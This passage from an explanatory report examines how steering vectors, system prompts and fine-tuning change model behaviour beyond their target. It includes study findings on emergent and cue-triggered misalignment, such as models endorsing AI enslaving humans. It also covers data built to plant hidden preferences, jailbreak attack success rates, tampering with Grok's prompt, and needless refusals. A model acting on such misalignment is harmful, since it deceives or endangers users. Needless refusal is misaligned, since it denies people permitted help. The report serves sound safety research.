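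The repair also worked against three kinds of attack that the search did not use. For one of them, strong steering raised attack success on the 14-billion-parameter model by 47.7 points with the original vectors and by 1.4 points with the repaired ones.

The repaired vectors kept 88% of the original vectors' intended effect on the larger Qwen model and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. Refusals of everyday instructions rose by at most half a percentage point compared with the original vectors. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose most on Llama, by 4.2 points. The original vector had pushed Llama's refusals of these requests below the unsteered rate, and the repair brought them back to about that rate.

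Both limits were necessary. In a test on Llama with the corrigibility vector, the full method left needless refusals 1.8 points below the unsteered level. Needless refusals rose by 13.2 points without the limit on refusals, and by 50.4 points with neither limit. Removing more than one direction didn't help much. Removing two made attacks on the smaller Qwen model succeed slightly less often, but it also eliminated more than half of the intended effect.

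The results are good evidence that engineers can separate much of the safety damage from the wanted effect. But the search protects only what its three goals measure, and none of them covers expertise, humour or the length of answers to unrelated prompts. The repaired vector could therefore still have many of the side effects in the cross-effect matrix. On the Qwen models, the repaired vector also made attacks less successful than they were without steering, so the repair did not simply restore the original behaviour.

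The method would help little with the firm's legal-opinion problem, because there the firm wants the model to refuse. Removing the part of the vector that makes the model refuse recipe requests would probably also remove what makes it refuse legal questions. The method changes the vector, but the software still adds it to every answer.

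## Side effects of system prompts

A system prompt is also present for every answer, but as text in the model's context. When the model writes a recipe, attention can draw on the firm's two sentences about legal opinions at every word. The rule in those sentences doesn't apply to recipes, but it may still make the answer more guarded or more likely to recommend a professional.

An extreme case occurred in May 2025, when someone changed the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok to make it give a particular response on a political topic. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a user who asked about a baseball player's salary got an explanation of claims about "white genocide" in South Africa.

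### The model's reading as the gate

When the rule in the firm's system prompt applies depends on how the model interprets the words "If the user asks for a legal opinion". The firm can't see a score or threshold for this, so if the model applies the rule too often, the firm can only reword it and test again.

Someone with access to a model's activations can see a little more. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave three open models a rule to output "dog" if a number was greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. When a model was processing a number above 5, they replaced its activation at one middle layer with the activation from a run on a number that was not above 5. The answer nearly always switched to "cat". When the replacement came from a run where the number was also above 5 but the rule had the two animals swapped, the answer almost never changed. So that layer represents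 whether the condition is true, separately from the answer. A firm that runs an open model might be able to monitor such a signal, but "asks for a legal opinion" is a much vaguer condition than "greater than 5".

Models often fail to follow conditional instructions. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, tested 15 models on 707 tasks with the system prompts of 50 real AI agents. All but the three weakest models followed 54% to 60% of plain instructions, but only 35% to 42% of those that applied under a condition. For four of the models, the researchers then deleted the condition from the conditional instructions that the model had failed to follow. The model complied in more than 30% of these cases, which suggests that it had misjudged the condition. Newer models probably do better. The test also left out cases where the condition was not met, so it did not measure how often models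 follow a conditional instruction when it does not apply.

*ContextAdapt* (2026) tested how well models handle exceptions to a default rule. In 3.5% of the relevant responses, models failed to apply an exception when they should have, and in 1.3% they applied one when they shouldn't have. At a rate of 1.3%, the firm's assistant would wrongly decline about 1,290 prompts a day. The true number would probably be lower, because the test included deliberately ambiguous cases.

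Making a rule's condition specific can reduce how often the rule is applied where it shouldn't be. In *GUARD* (2026), a language model compared two sets of rules for an AI agent and concluded that rules with broadly worded triggers applied to nearly every task and harmed tasks the agent could already do. Rules tied to a concrete action or phrase did better. This is the model's explanation of the results, not a measurement of how often the rules were applied.

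### How instructions compete

The firm will probably add its rule to a prompt that already contains many others. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, mostly about words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed all the rules.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
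|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

A longer list gives a model more chances to fail, even if each rule is as easy to follow as before. If a model follows each of N rules independently with probability p, the share of perfect essays is pᴺ. Sonnet 5's result for 10 rules implies that p is 99.4%, which would give 77% perfect essays with 40 rules. The actual share was 24%, which implies that p fell to 96.5%, so the rules interfered with each other. Rules in a real system prompt rarely all apply to the same answer, so they may interfere less. The firm should still check whether its new rule makes the assistant neglect an old one, such as an instruction about tone.

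The firm should use a program for these checks where possible. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a study in which an LLM judge found that 66% of answers followed all ten instructions, while a program found only 21%. In another study it reviews, compliance with a single instruction fell by more than 11% over a 50-turn conversation, and compliance with several fell by more than 38%. The firm's rule could therefore fail on the fiftieth message even if it works on the first.

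### Losing accuracy on the task itself

Instructions can also interfere with the user's task. According to *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), a formatting instruction lowered MMLU accuracy by about 6 to 10 points in every model tested. The paper also reports that the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on school mathematics fell from 93% on single problems to 27% on chains of three. The instruction can't explain the whole fall, because the task changed too.

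In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved and added five requirements derived from its correct answer, such as the answer's length or a word it contained. These requirements should have made no difference, because the correct answer already met them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of its problems again, and models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved 65% to 82% of theirs.

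These figures exaggerate the harm because the test used only problems that the model had already solved, so its score could fall but not rise. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to the same length without adding requirements, and six models solved 93% to 98% of them. With the requirements, they solved 3 to 8 percentage points fewer, which is a better estimate of the effect on mathematics. The effect of the firm's rule on recipes may be smaller, since these requirements applied to the task and the firm's rule does not.

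An instruction can make answers more expensive without making them less accurate. Programmers often give coding agents a file of standing instructions, which works much like a system prompt. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that such files consistently increased cost and the number of steps but had no significant effect on success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs, but it could only rule out changes larger than 10 to 15 points.

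### Personas and brevity

Many system prompts give the model a persona, such as an expert in mathematics. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. But a "safety monitor" persona raised refusals on a set of jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9%.

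A persona matched to each subject lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU accuracy from 68.4% to 46.3%. In social science the score was 21.8%, below chance, so the persona may have disrupted the format of the answers more than the model's knowledge. The study covered only small models.

Personas can also help, depending on the model. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), personas raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10.4 points, lowered the accuracy of a model with Africa-specific training by 5 to 6 points, and changed GPT-OSS 120B's by only 0.3. *Who's Asking?* (2025) reports that adding a description of the user that was unrelated to the question reduced models' accuracy on PubMedQA by up to 55% of its original level. The firm should therefore test a line such as "Most of our users are tenants" as carefully as it would test a rule.

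An instruction to be brief is meant to shorten answers, so any loss of correctness is a side effect. In *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025), adding "Please write as concisely as possible" raised conciseness scores by 12.4 points and lowered correctness by 1.7. How much such an instruction shortens answers depends on the model. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' by 15%.

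### The Claude Code brevity instruction

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes how an instruction to be brief made the coding tool Claude Code worse. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to the tool's system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail" and text between tool calls to 25 words.

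Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it on 16 April. Users were already complaining about Claude Code because one earlier change had lowered the default reasoning effort and another had introduced a bug that deleted the model's previous reasoning. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

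During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. With many evaluations, one score may fall by chance, but a drop on both models makes that less likely. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

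xAI had used the same method in July 2025, after an update accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's statement, which blames three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The other two told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human. They look like harmless advice on style, but xAI found that the instruction about tone made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, even unsavoury ones, when it should have responded responsibly.

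### Testing one line at a time

A tester can measure the effect of a line by removing it from the finished prompt or by adding it to the original one, then running the same out-of-scope prompts with and without it. The two methods can disagree when lines interact. Suppose a prompt has two lines about length, A and B, and the model gets these scores on a coding test:

| | Neither line | Only A | Only B | Both |
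|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines with overlapping effects | 80 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| Lines harmful only in combination | 80 | 80 | 80 | 77 |

If either of two lines is enough to cause a side effect, removing just one from the full prompt changes nothing, so both look harmless. If the side effect requires both lines, adding just one changes nothing. A firm should therefore test both removing lines from the full prompt and adding them individually, especially as Anthropic found that its brevity line did harm in combination with other prompt changes.

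The test also needs a control for the extra text. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) found that a longer wording of the same instruction lowered compliance by 6.7 points. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) includes a control that replaces an instruction with a sentence labeled as background, not a requirement. That sentence still mentions requirements, so a plain statement of fact is probably more neutral. The firm's rule has 20 words, so the control could be this line of the same length: "This assistant is available on the website and in the app. It gives each answer in the same conversation window."

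A rule about something unrelated makes a second useful control, such as "If the user asks for a horoscope, decline politely and suggest an astrologer." It shows whether any instruction to decline makes the assistant more cautious. The firm might get these results:

| Line added | Legal questions declined | Near misses declined | Ordinary answers that suggest a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 6% |
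| Neutral line | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| Horoscope rule | 3% | 2% | 9% |
| Legal rule, first sentence only | 95% | 31% | 12% |
| Legal rule, both sentences | 94% | 22% | 11% |

The neutral line has no effect, so prompt length isn't the problem. With the full legal rule, 5% of ordinary answers, or 4,950 a day, gain a suggestion to consult a professional. These additions wouldn't show up in a count of refusals. The horoscope rule accounts for 3 of those 5 points, so much of the effect seems to come from having any rule about declining. The sentence "Answer all other questions as usual" is worth keeping because it cuts refusals of near misses from 31% to 22%.

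### Inserting the rule only when needed

Anyone at the firm can read a rule in a system prompt, compare it with an earlier version and delete it without access to the weights. A prompt can also give a preview of fine-tuning's side effects without training the model. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found that when the two methods targeted the same trait, the changes they caused in unrelated traits had a correlation of 0.58.

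The firm can keep the rule readable and avoid most of its side effects by inserting it only when a classifier detects a legal question. This makes the rule a targeted intervention whose trigger the firm can log and adjust.

Suppose the classifier catches 90% of legal questions and wrongly flags 0.1% of other prompts. It would insert the rule 999 times a day, 99 of them wrongly. The rule still begins with "If", so the model also checks whether each prompt is a legal question. If the model declined 22% of the 99 prompts, as it did with near misses in the example, it would make about 22 wrongful refusals a day. The true number would probably be higher, because the model may misjudge the same prompts as the classifier. The second check also causes more misses. If the model declines 94% of the legal questions that the classifier catches, the assistant declines only about 85% of all legal questions.

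The firm must also decide where to insert the rule. In one study that Kutomanov reviews, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share of requirements that models met by 22.3 percentage points. But when Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, compliance rose on two of five models, fell on two and didn't clearly change on the other. The software can remove the rule once the conversation moves on, but the refusal stays in the conversation history and may still affect later answers.

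Hu and colleagues tested a related design that used a gate to switch on a LoRA adapter instead of inserting text. They trained the adapter to reproduce answers that a persona had improved. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the gate opened for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73% to 78% of safety prompts. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, compared with 69.0% when every question came with a matching persona. The gated adapter raised refusals of harmful requests from 60.3% to 63.7%, about half the gain from persona prompts, which raised them to 67.3%.

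## Side effects of fine-tuning

A system prompt affects answers only while it is in the model's context. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which the model uses for every prompt, so a behavior learned on one kind of question can appear in answers to any other kind. Removing the behavior usually takes more training.

### Why training on one case changes others

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the example answers. For a question q with an answer of T tokens, the usual loss is

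loss = −(1/T) Σ ln P(aₜ | q, earlier tokens of the answer)

Training lowers the average of this quantity over the examples. If the firm trains only on legal questions, the average includes no recipe requests, so changes in the answers to those requests don't raise the loss, however large they are.

They change because the prompts share weights. Suppose that a model's tendency to refuse is a score w · h, where h is the activation and w is a list of weights. A training step that raises the score for a legal question with activation h_L adds a small multiple of h_L to w. The score of any other prompt then changes in proportion to h_L · h. Let the first entry of h represent legal content and the second a request for advice, and let the multiple be 0.1:

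| Prompt | Activation | Change after legal example | Change after adding a recipe example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Would I win if I sued?" | (2, 1) | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| "What does 'tort' mean?" | (2, 0) | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| "How should I cook this?" | (0, 1) | +0.1 | 0 |

Training on the recipe example, which has a normal answer, subtracts 0.1 × (0, 1) from w. This protects recipes but not the definition, which now moves as much as the legal question. The firm would need near misses, such as the definition, in its training data as well as ordinary prompts.

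Real models have many layers, but there is evidence of similar overlap in them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared how narrow training shifted activations on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, and found moderate to high overlap between the two sets of shifts.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a side effect that spread through several generations of ChatGPT models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for the check to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

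The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most goblin mentions came from one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. That personality, Nerdy, had a system prompt asking for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained the Nerdy personality with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers with either word.

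OpenAI had applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions came from other responses. To see whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. The absolute increases may still have differed greatly, since a rise from 1% to 3% of answers and a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% are both a tripling. But the rise without the prompt shows that the habit was not confined to Nerdy responses.

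Some of the answers generated during reinforcement learning became examples for later fine-tuning, which probably reinforced the habit by making the next model more likely to produce the same words. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The data also mentioned frogs, but most of those uses were legitimate.

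OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. It never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, which is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant, and it appeared there twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

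OpenAI's account is convincing about where the habit was strongest and which reward encouraged it. It is less conclusive about how much each step contributed, because it describes no pair of training runs that differed only in the reward. A single mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless and no benchmark score fell, so OpenAI could find the change only by comparing word frequencies between models.

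### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also have dangerous effects on unrelated answers. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) expand on an experiment they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code in response to new coding requests more than 80% of the time.

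The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to coding, such as what to do about boredom or a disappointing husband. It gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful, deceptive or hostile ones, 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Some answers recommended violence or called for AI to enslave humans. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Because the researchers selected the questions, these rates don't show how often misaligned answers would occur in ordinary use, but the rise from zero to 20% is still a large side effect.

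In control experiments, training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment, so fine-tuning on code alone wasn't responsible. Training on the same insecure code didn't cause it either when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests also did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals could have missed the problem.

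Stopping training early to limit misalignment can also limit how well the model learns the intended task. In a Qwen coding model, the versions trained on insecure code began to show more signs of misalignment than those trained on secure code after about 40 training steps. Their performance on the coding task had begun to diverge before that, but it continued to improve afterwards, so stopping at step 40 would have lost some of the intended learning.

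Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested the effect much more broadly. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on 3,202 test items. They removed items from the same field as the training data and expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

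Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of the bad behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Average shift (Δ) | Coherent answers (points) | Ability tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
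| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Models trained on the same prompts with good answers had shifts near zero, so the content of the answers caused most of the change. Model size did not predict how large the shift was. The two newest models were the most resistant, but for Qwen 3.8 this may be because the LoRA training reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each result comes from a single training run and excludes incoherent answers, which were common in some models.

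The original eight questions can miss changes in a model's behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on one mathematics dataset also produced none but shifted deception by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

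Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads so far. Fine-tuning may spread it by undoing a model's safety training, but this can't be the full explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found misalignment in a base model, which had never had such training. Another explanation is that models already represent a harmful character and that narrow training strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which removing a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding the same directions to an untouched model made it broadly misaligned.

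### When the test has the wrong format

A test can also miss a side effect because its prompts look different from the training examples. If every example has the same system prompt or layout, the model may learn to show the behaviour only when that pattern is present, which is called conditionalisation. A tester who leaves out the pattern then finds no side effect, although users whose prompts resemble the training data would see it.

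In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked fine-tuned models the usual questions with and without cues from the training data. In one case, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, and the cue was a reference to the sea, such as "fishing trip" in place of "road trip". For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

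| Training | Misaligned, plain questions | Misaligned, with cues |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat (GPT-4o) | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat (GPT-4o) | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats (GPT-4o) | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | near 0% | 7.1% |

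Mixing in just 10% ordinary chat made the model look safe on the standard test, but a quarter of its answers in the other format were misaligned. Training on ordinary chat afterwards worked much better but did not remove the effect completely. The result in the last row also corrects the original study, which found no broad misalignment when the user asked for insecure code.

The cue in that teaching experiment was a note saying that the user was preparing class materials. It had little effect on GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time, so the result depends on the model.

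The firm could make the same mistake if it trained every legal refusal under one system prompt and then tested the model without that prompt. It should ask its out-of-scope questions in the training format, in the format users will see, and in at least one other. The near misses matter most because they share wording and subject with the training data.

Conditionalisation also complicates tests of inoculation prompting, a method that adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out afterwards. The request is meant to account for the behaviour, so that training changes the weights less. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1 with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time without inoculation, while seven of ten models trained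 with it did so in at most 1% of answers. But the rate was close to 100% when the prompt included the instruction, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" set off the behaviour in some models.

Part of such a method's apparent benefit may therefore come from making the test prompts less like the training prompts. A useful control is to train another copy with an irrelevant instruction in the same position. If that copy also looks safe, training may have tied the behaviour to prompts that contain the added text.

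### Mixing in ordinary data and penalising drift

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several ways to limit spread during training. One adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

total loss = training loss + λ × KL divergence from the original model

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The software computes the divergence on the training prompts, so the penalty doesn't directly protect recipes. The penalty restrains the whole update, including the part that teaches the wanted behaviour.

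Another method mixes ordinary questions and answers into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues developed a way to choose these examples, favouring answers to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. They left out refusals because including them had made the trained model less coherent.

The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B after training on subtly harmful legal advice, which stands in for whatever a customer wants to teach. A good method therefore scores high in the last column and low in the other two.

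| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Harmful, legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning without protection | 25.3% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| KL penalty | 2.2% | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| Penalty on changes to activations | 26.8% | 19.9% | 22.0% |
| Steering during training | 1.0% | 5.7% | 3.9% |
| Inoculation prompt | 16.5% | 13.6% | 18.1% |
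| 5% ordinary data | 2.3% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| 5% selected data | 0.8% | 15.0% | 21.7% |

Selected data gave the best balance but required 5% more examples. The KL penalty and steering prevented most of the spread but also much of the intended learning. In a separate test, the researchers redefined arithmetic symbols and taught the model the new meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, while the KL penalty kept it at 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm when the task was answering questions in Faroese, so it seems to be a problem mainly when the new behaviour contradicts the old.

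These are single runs, and the general questions were not about law, so the results for mixed data don't rule out the kind of hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. The firm should include near misses with normal answers in the added data, and test on other near misses that it kept out of training.

### Steering during training

Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training, then removes it before the model is used. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training does less to build it into the weights. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, used this method to teach a Qwen model 1,000 recent facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made the model more likely to invent information. With preventative steering, the model invented information about as often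 as it had before training, and its accuracy was 79%. When steering was instead applied after ordinary fine-tuning to reach the same rate of invention, accuracy was 37%.

Chen and Arditi checked for wider damage with MMLU, which barely changed. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the method on three models and added three safety tests. They used training data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy, and raised the steering strength from 0 to 3. With hallucination, attacks from the HarmBench test succeeded far less often:

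| Model | Attack success, strength 0 | Attack success, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, so they did not reflect this change. The trait fell much less than attack success and stayed at 70% or above on every model.

Much of this improvement may have come from reversing damage from fine-tuning. At steering strength 0, attacks on Llama succeeded 61% of the time after training on hallucination data and 8% after training on sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened refusals and that steering counteracted this. They measured attack success only on fine-tuned models, so it is unclear whether steering did more than restore the original level of refusal.

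For sycophancy, the changes were smaller and the safety tests gave conflicting results. On the larger Qwen model, HarmBench attack success started and ended at 48%, while compliance with unsafe requests in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. On Llama, HarmBench results got worse and XSTest results improved. Each data point comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. Still, a developer who used only one of these tests could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

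Steering during training can also stop a model from learning. When Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a small Qwen model mathematics, its accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. When they added a vector for evil behaviour during training, accuracy stayed at 66% at low strength and fell to 38% at a higher strength.

### Predicting side effects from the training data

Finding a side effect before training would take less compute than finding it afterward. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run the original model on the training examples and average the activations at the last token. They then add this average to the activations on test questions, as if it were a steering vector, and see how the answers change.

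They tried this on data that looked harmless but was designed to give a model a preference, such as naming pandas as its favourite animal. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in the data. For Qwen 3 14B, the results were:

| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
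| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions were close. The method greatly underestimated the preference for Reagan and got the direction wrong for New York. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths and used the best result as the prediction, which a developer could not do without knowing the outcome. The method used about 20% as much GPU time as training, so it could help a firm decide which datasets to examine first. However, it can only detect changes in behaviours that the test questions cover.

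The model's activations may also help choose those questions. Zhang and colleagues found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict which evaluation questions would get misaligned answers afterwards.

### Couplings from earlier training

A side effect of fine-tuning can come from older training data, so the new data may look harmless. Hahm and colleagues started with models trained on their documents about characters with two habits. These models almost never showed either habit. After fine-tuning on only one of the habits, they showed the other in 23% to 93% of relevant answers. For example, a model trained to show an interest in quantum mechanics began to state that it wanted to subjugate humanity, like the alien in the documents. The same fine-tuning never produced the second habit in models that had not been trained on the documents.

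The effect was fairly specific. After training on a similar habit that the documents did not mention, such as an interest in chemistry, a Qwen model showed the second habit in at most 10% of its answers. A developer could therefore run several harmless-looking fine-tunes without discovering the connection.

Links can also form between traits described in separate documents. Some documents described Ducky, a rubber-duck character that discourages friendships, and others described a character that discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of relevant answers, although no document had paired that style with whisky. In the other two versions of this experiment, the rates were 71% and 100%.

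The documents stated the links unusually plainly, often presenting one habit as a sign of the other, so links in ordinary text may be weaker. But a firm that fine-tunes another company's model usually can't inspect the earlier training data. It can look for some of these links by prompting the model. When Hahm and colleagues merely instructed the model to show the first habit, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. Once they knew which habit to expect, they could also train the model against it before fine-tuning, which then no longer brought it out.

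## Comparing the methods on the same tests

The results so far come from different models, prompts and intervention strengths, so they don't show which method does the least damage. When Sprejer and colleagues compared prompting with Auto Steer, for instance, prompting did less harm but also barely changed the larger model's behaviour. A few studies have run many methods on the same model and questions. Their results mostly favour prompting, but they tested interventions that were always on.

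### What a fair comparison needs

The methods have to be equally effective in the target case, because almost any intervention does less damage when it is weaker. Suppose the firm's system prompt makes the assistant decline 94% of legal questions and 0.5% of other prompts, and an ungated steering vector gives these results:

| Strength | Legal questions declined | Other prompts declined |
|---|---|---|
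| 1 | 70% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 98% | 3.0% |

At strength 1, the vector looks safer than the system prompt, but at strength 3 it looks six times as damaging. The firm would need a strength of about 2.5 to match the prompt's 94%. A straight line between the last two rows gives an estimated wrongful refusal rate of 1.8% at that strength, which is higher than the prompt's. Damage often rises steeply with strength, so the firm should test that strength rather than rely on this estimate.

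This is why a comparison needs the whole curve of efficacy against side effects. A system prompt has no numerical strength, but the firm can write milder and firmer versions and plot their results. For LoRA, it can scale the correction BA up or down. The firm should also spend similar effort on each method, because trying 14 strengths of a vector and only one wording of a prompt would favor the vector.

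The model, the out-of-scope prompts and the gate must also be the same for every method.

### AxBench and the dispute over SAEs

*AxBench* traces steering vectors for language models to 2022 work that proposed them as an alternative to expensive fine-tuning and unreliable searches for a good prompt. Its own results, published in 2025, count against that idea, because prompting performed much better than steering.

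The benchmark has 500 concepts, and the task is to make a model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers to everyday instructions. An LLM judge scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept (C), how well it follows the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any score is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method can't make up for incoherent text by often mentioning a concept such as baseball. SAE features did worse than much simpler methods, even though the concepts came from a published list of SAE feature labels.

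Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, doubted the features' labels. Language models had written them from text on which each feature was active, and such labels can misdescribe what a feature does when someone amplifies it. They instead matched features to tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. For every feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share predicted best. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts and kept the 50 best matches. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with each matched feature, choosing a separate strength for each.

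With these labels, features from several forums scored about as well as the LoRA result in *AxBench*, but prompting still scored higher. On concept expression alone, the gap between the features and prompting had mostly closed, so the rest of prompting's lead must come largely from relevance and fluency, which count here as side effects. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in production.

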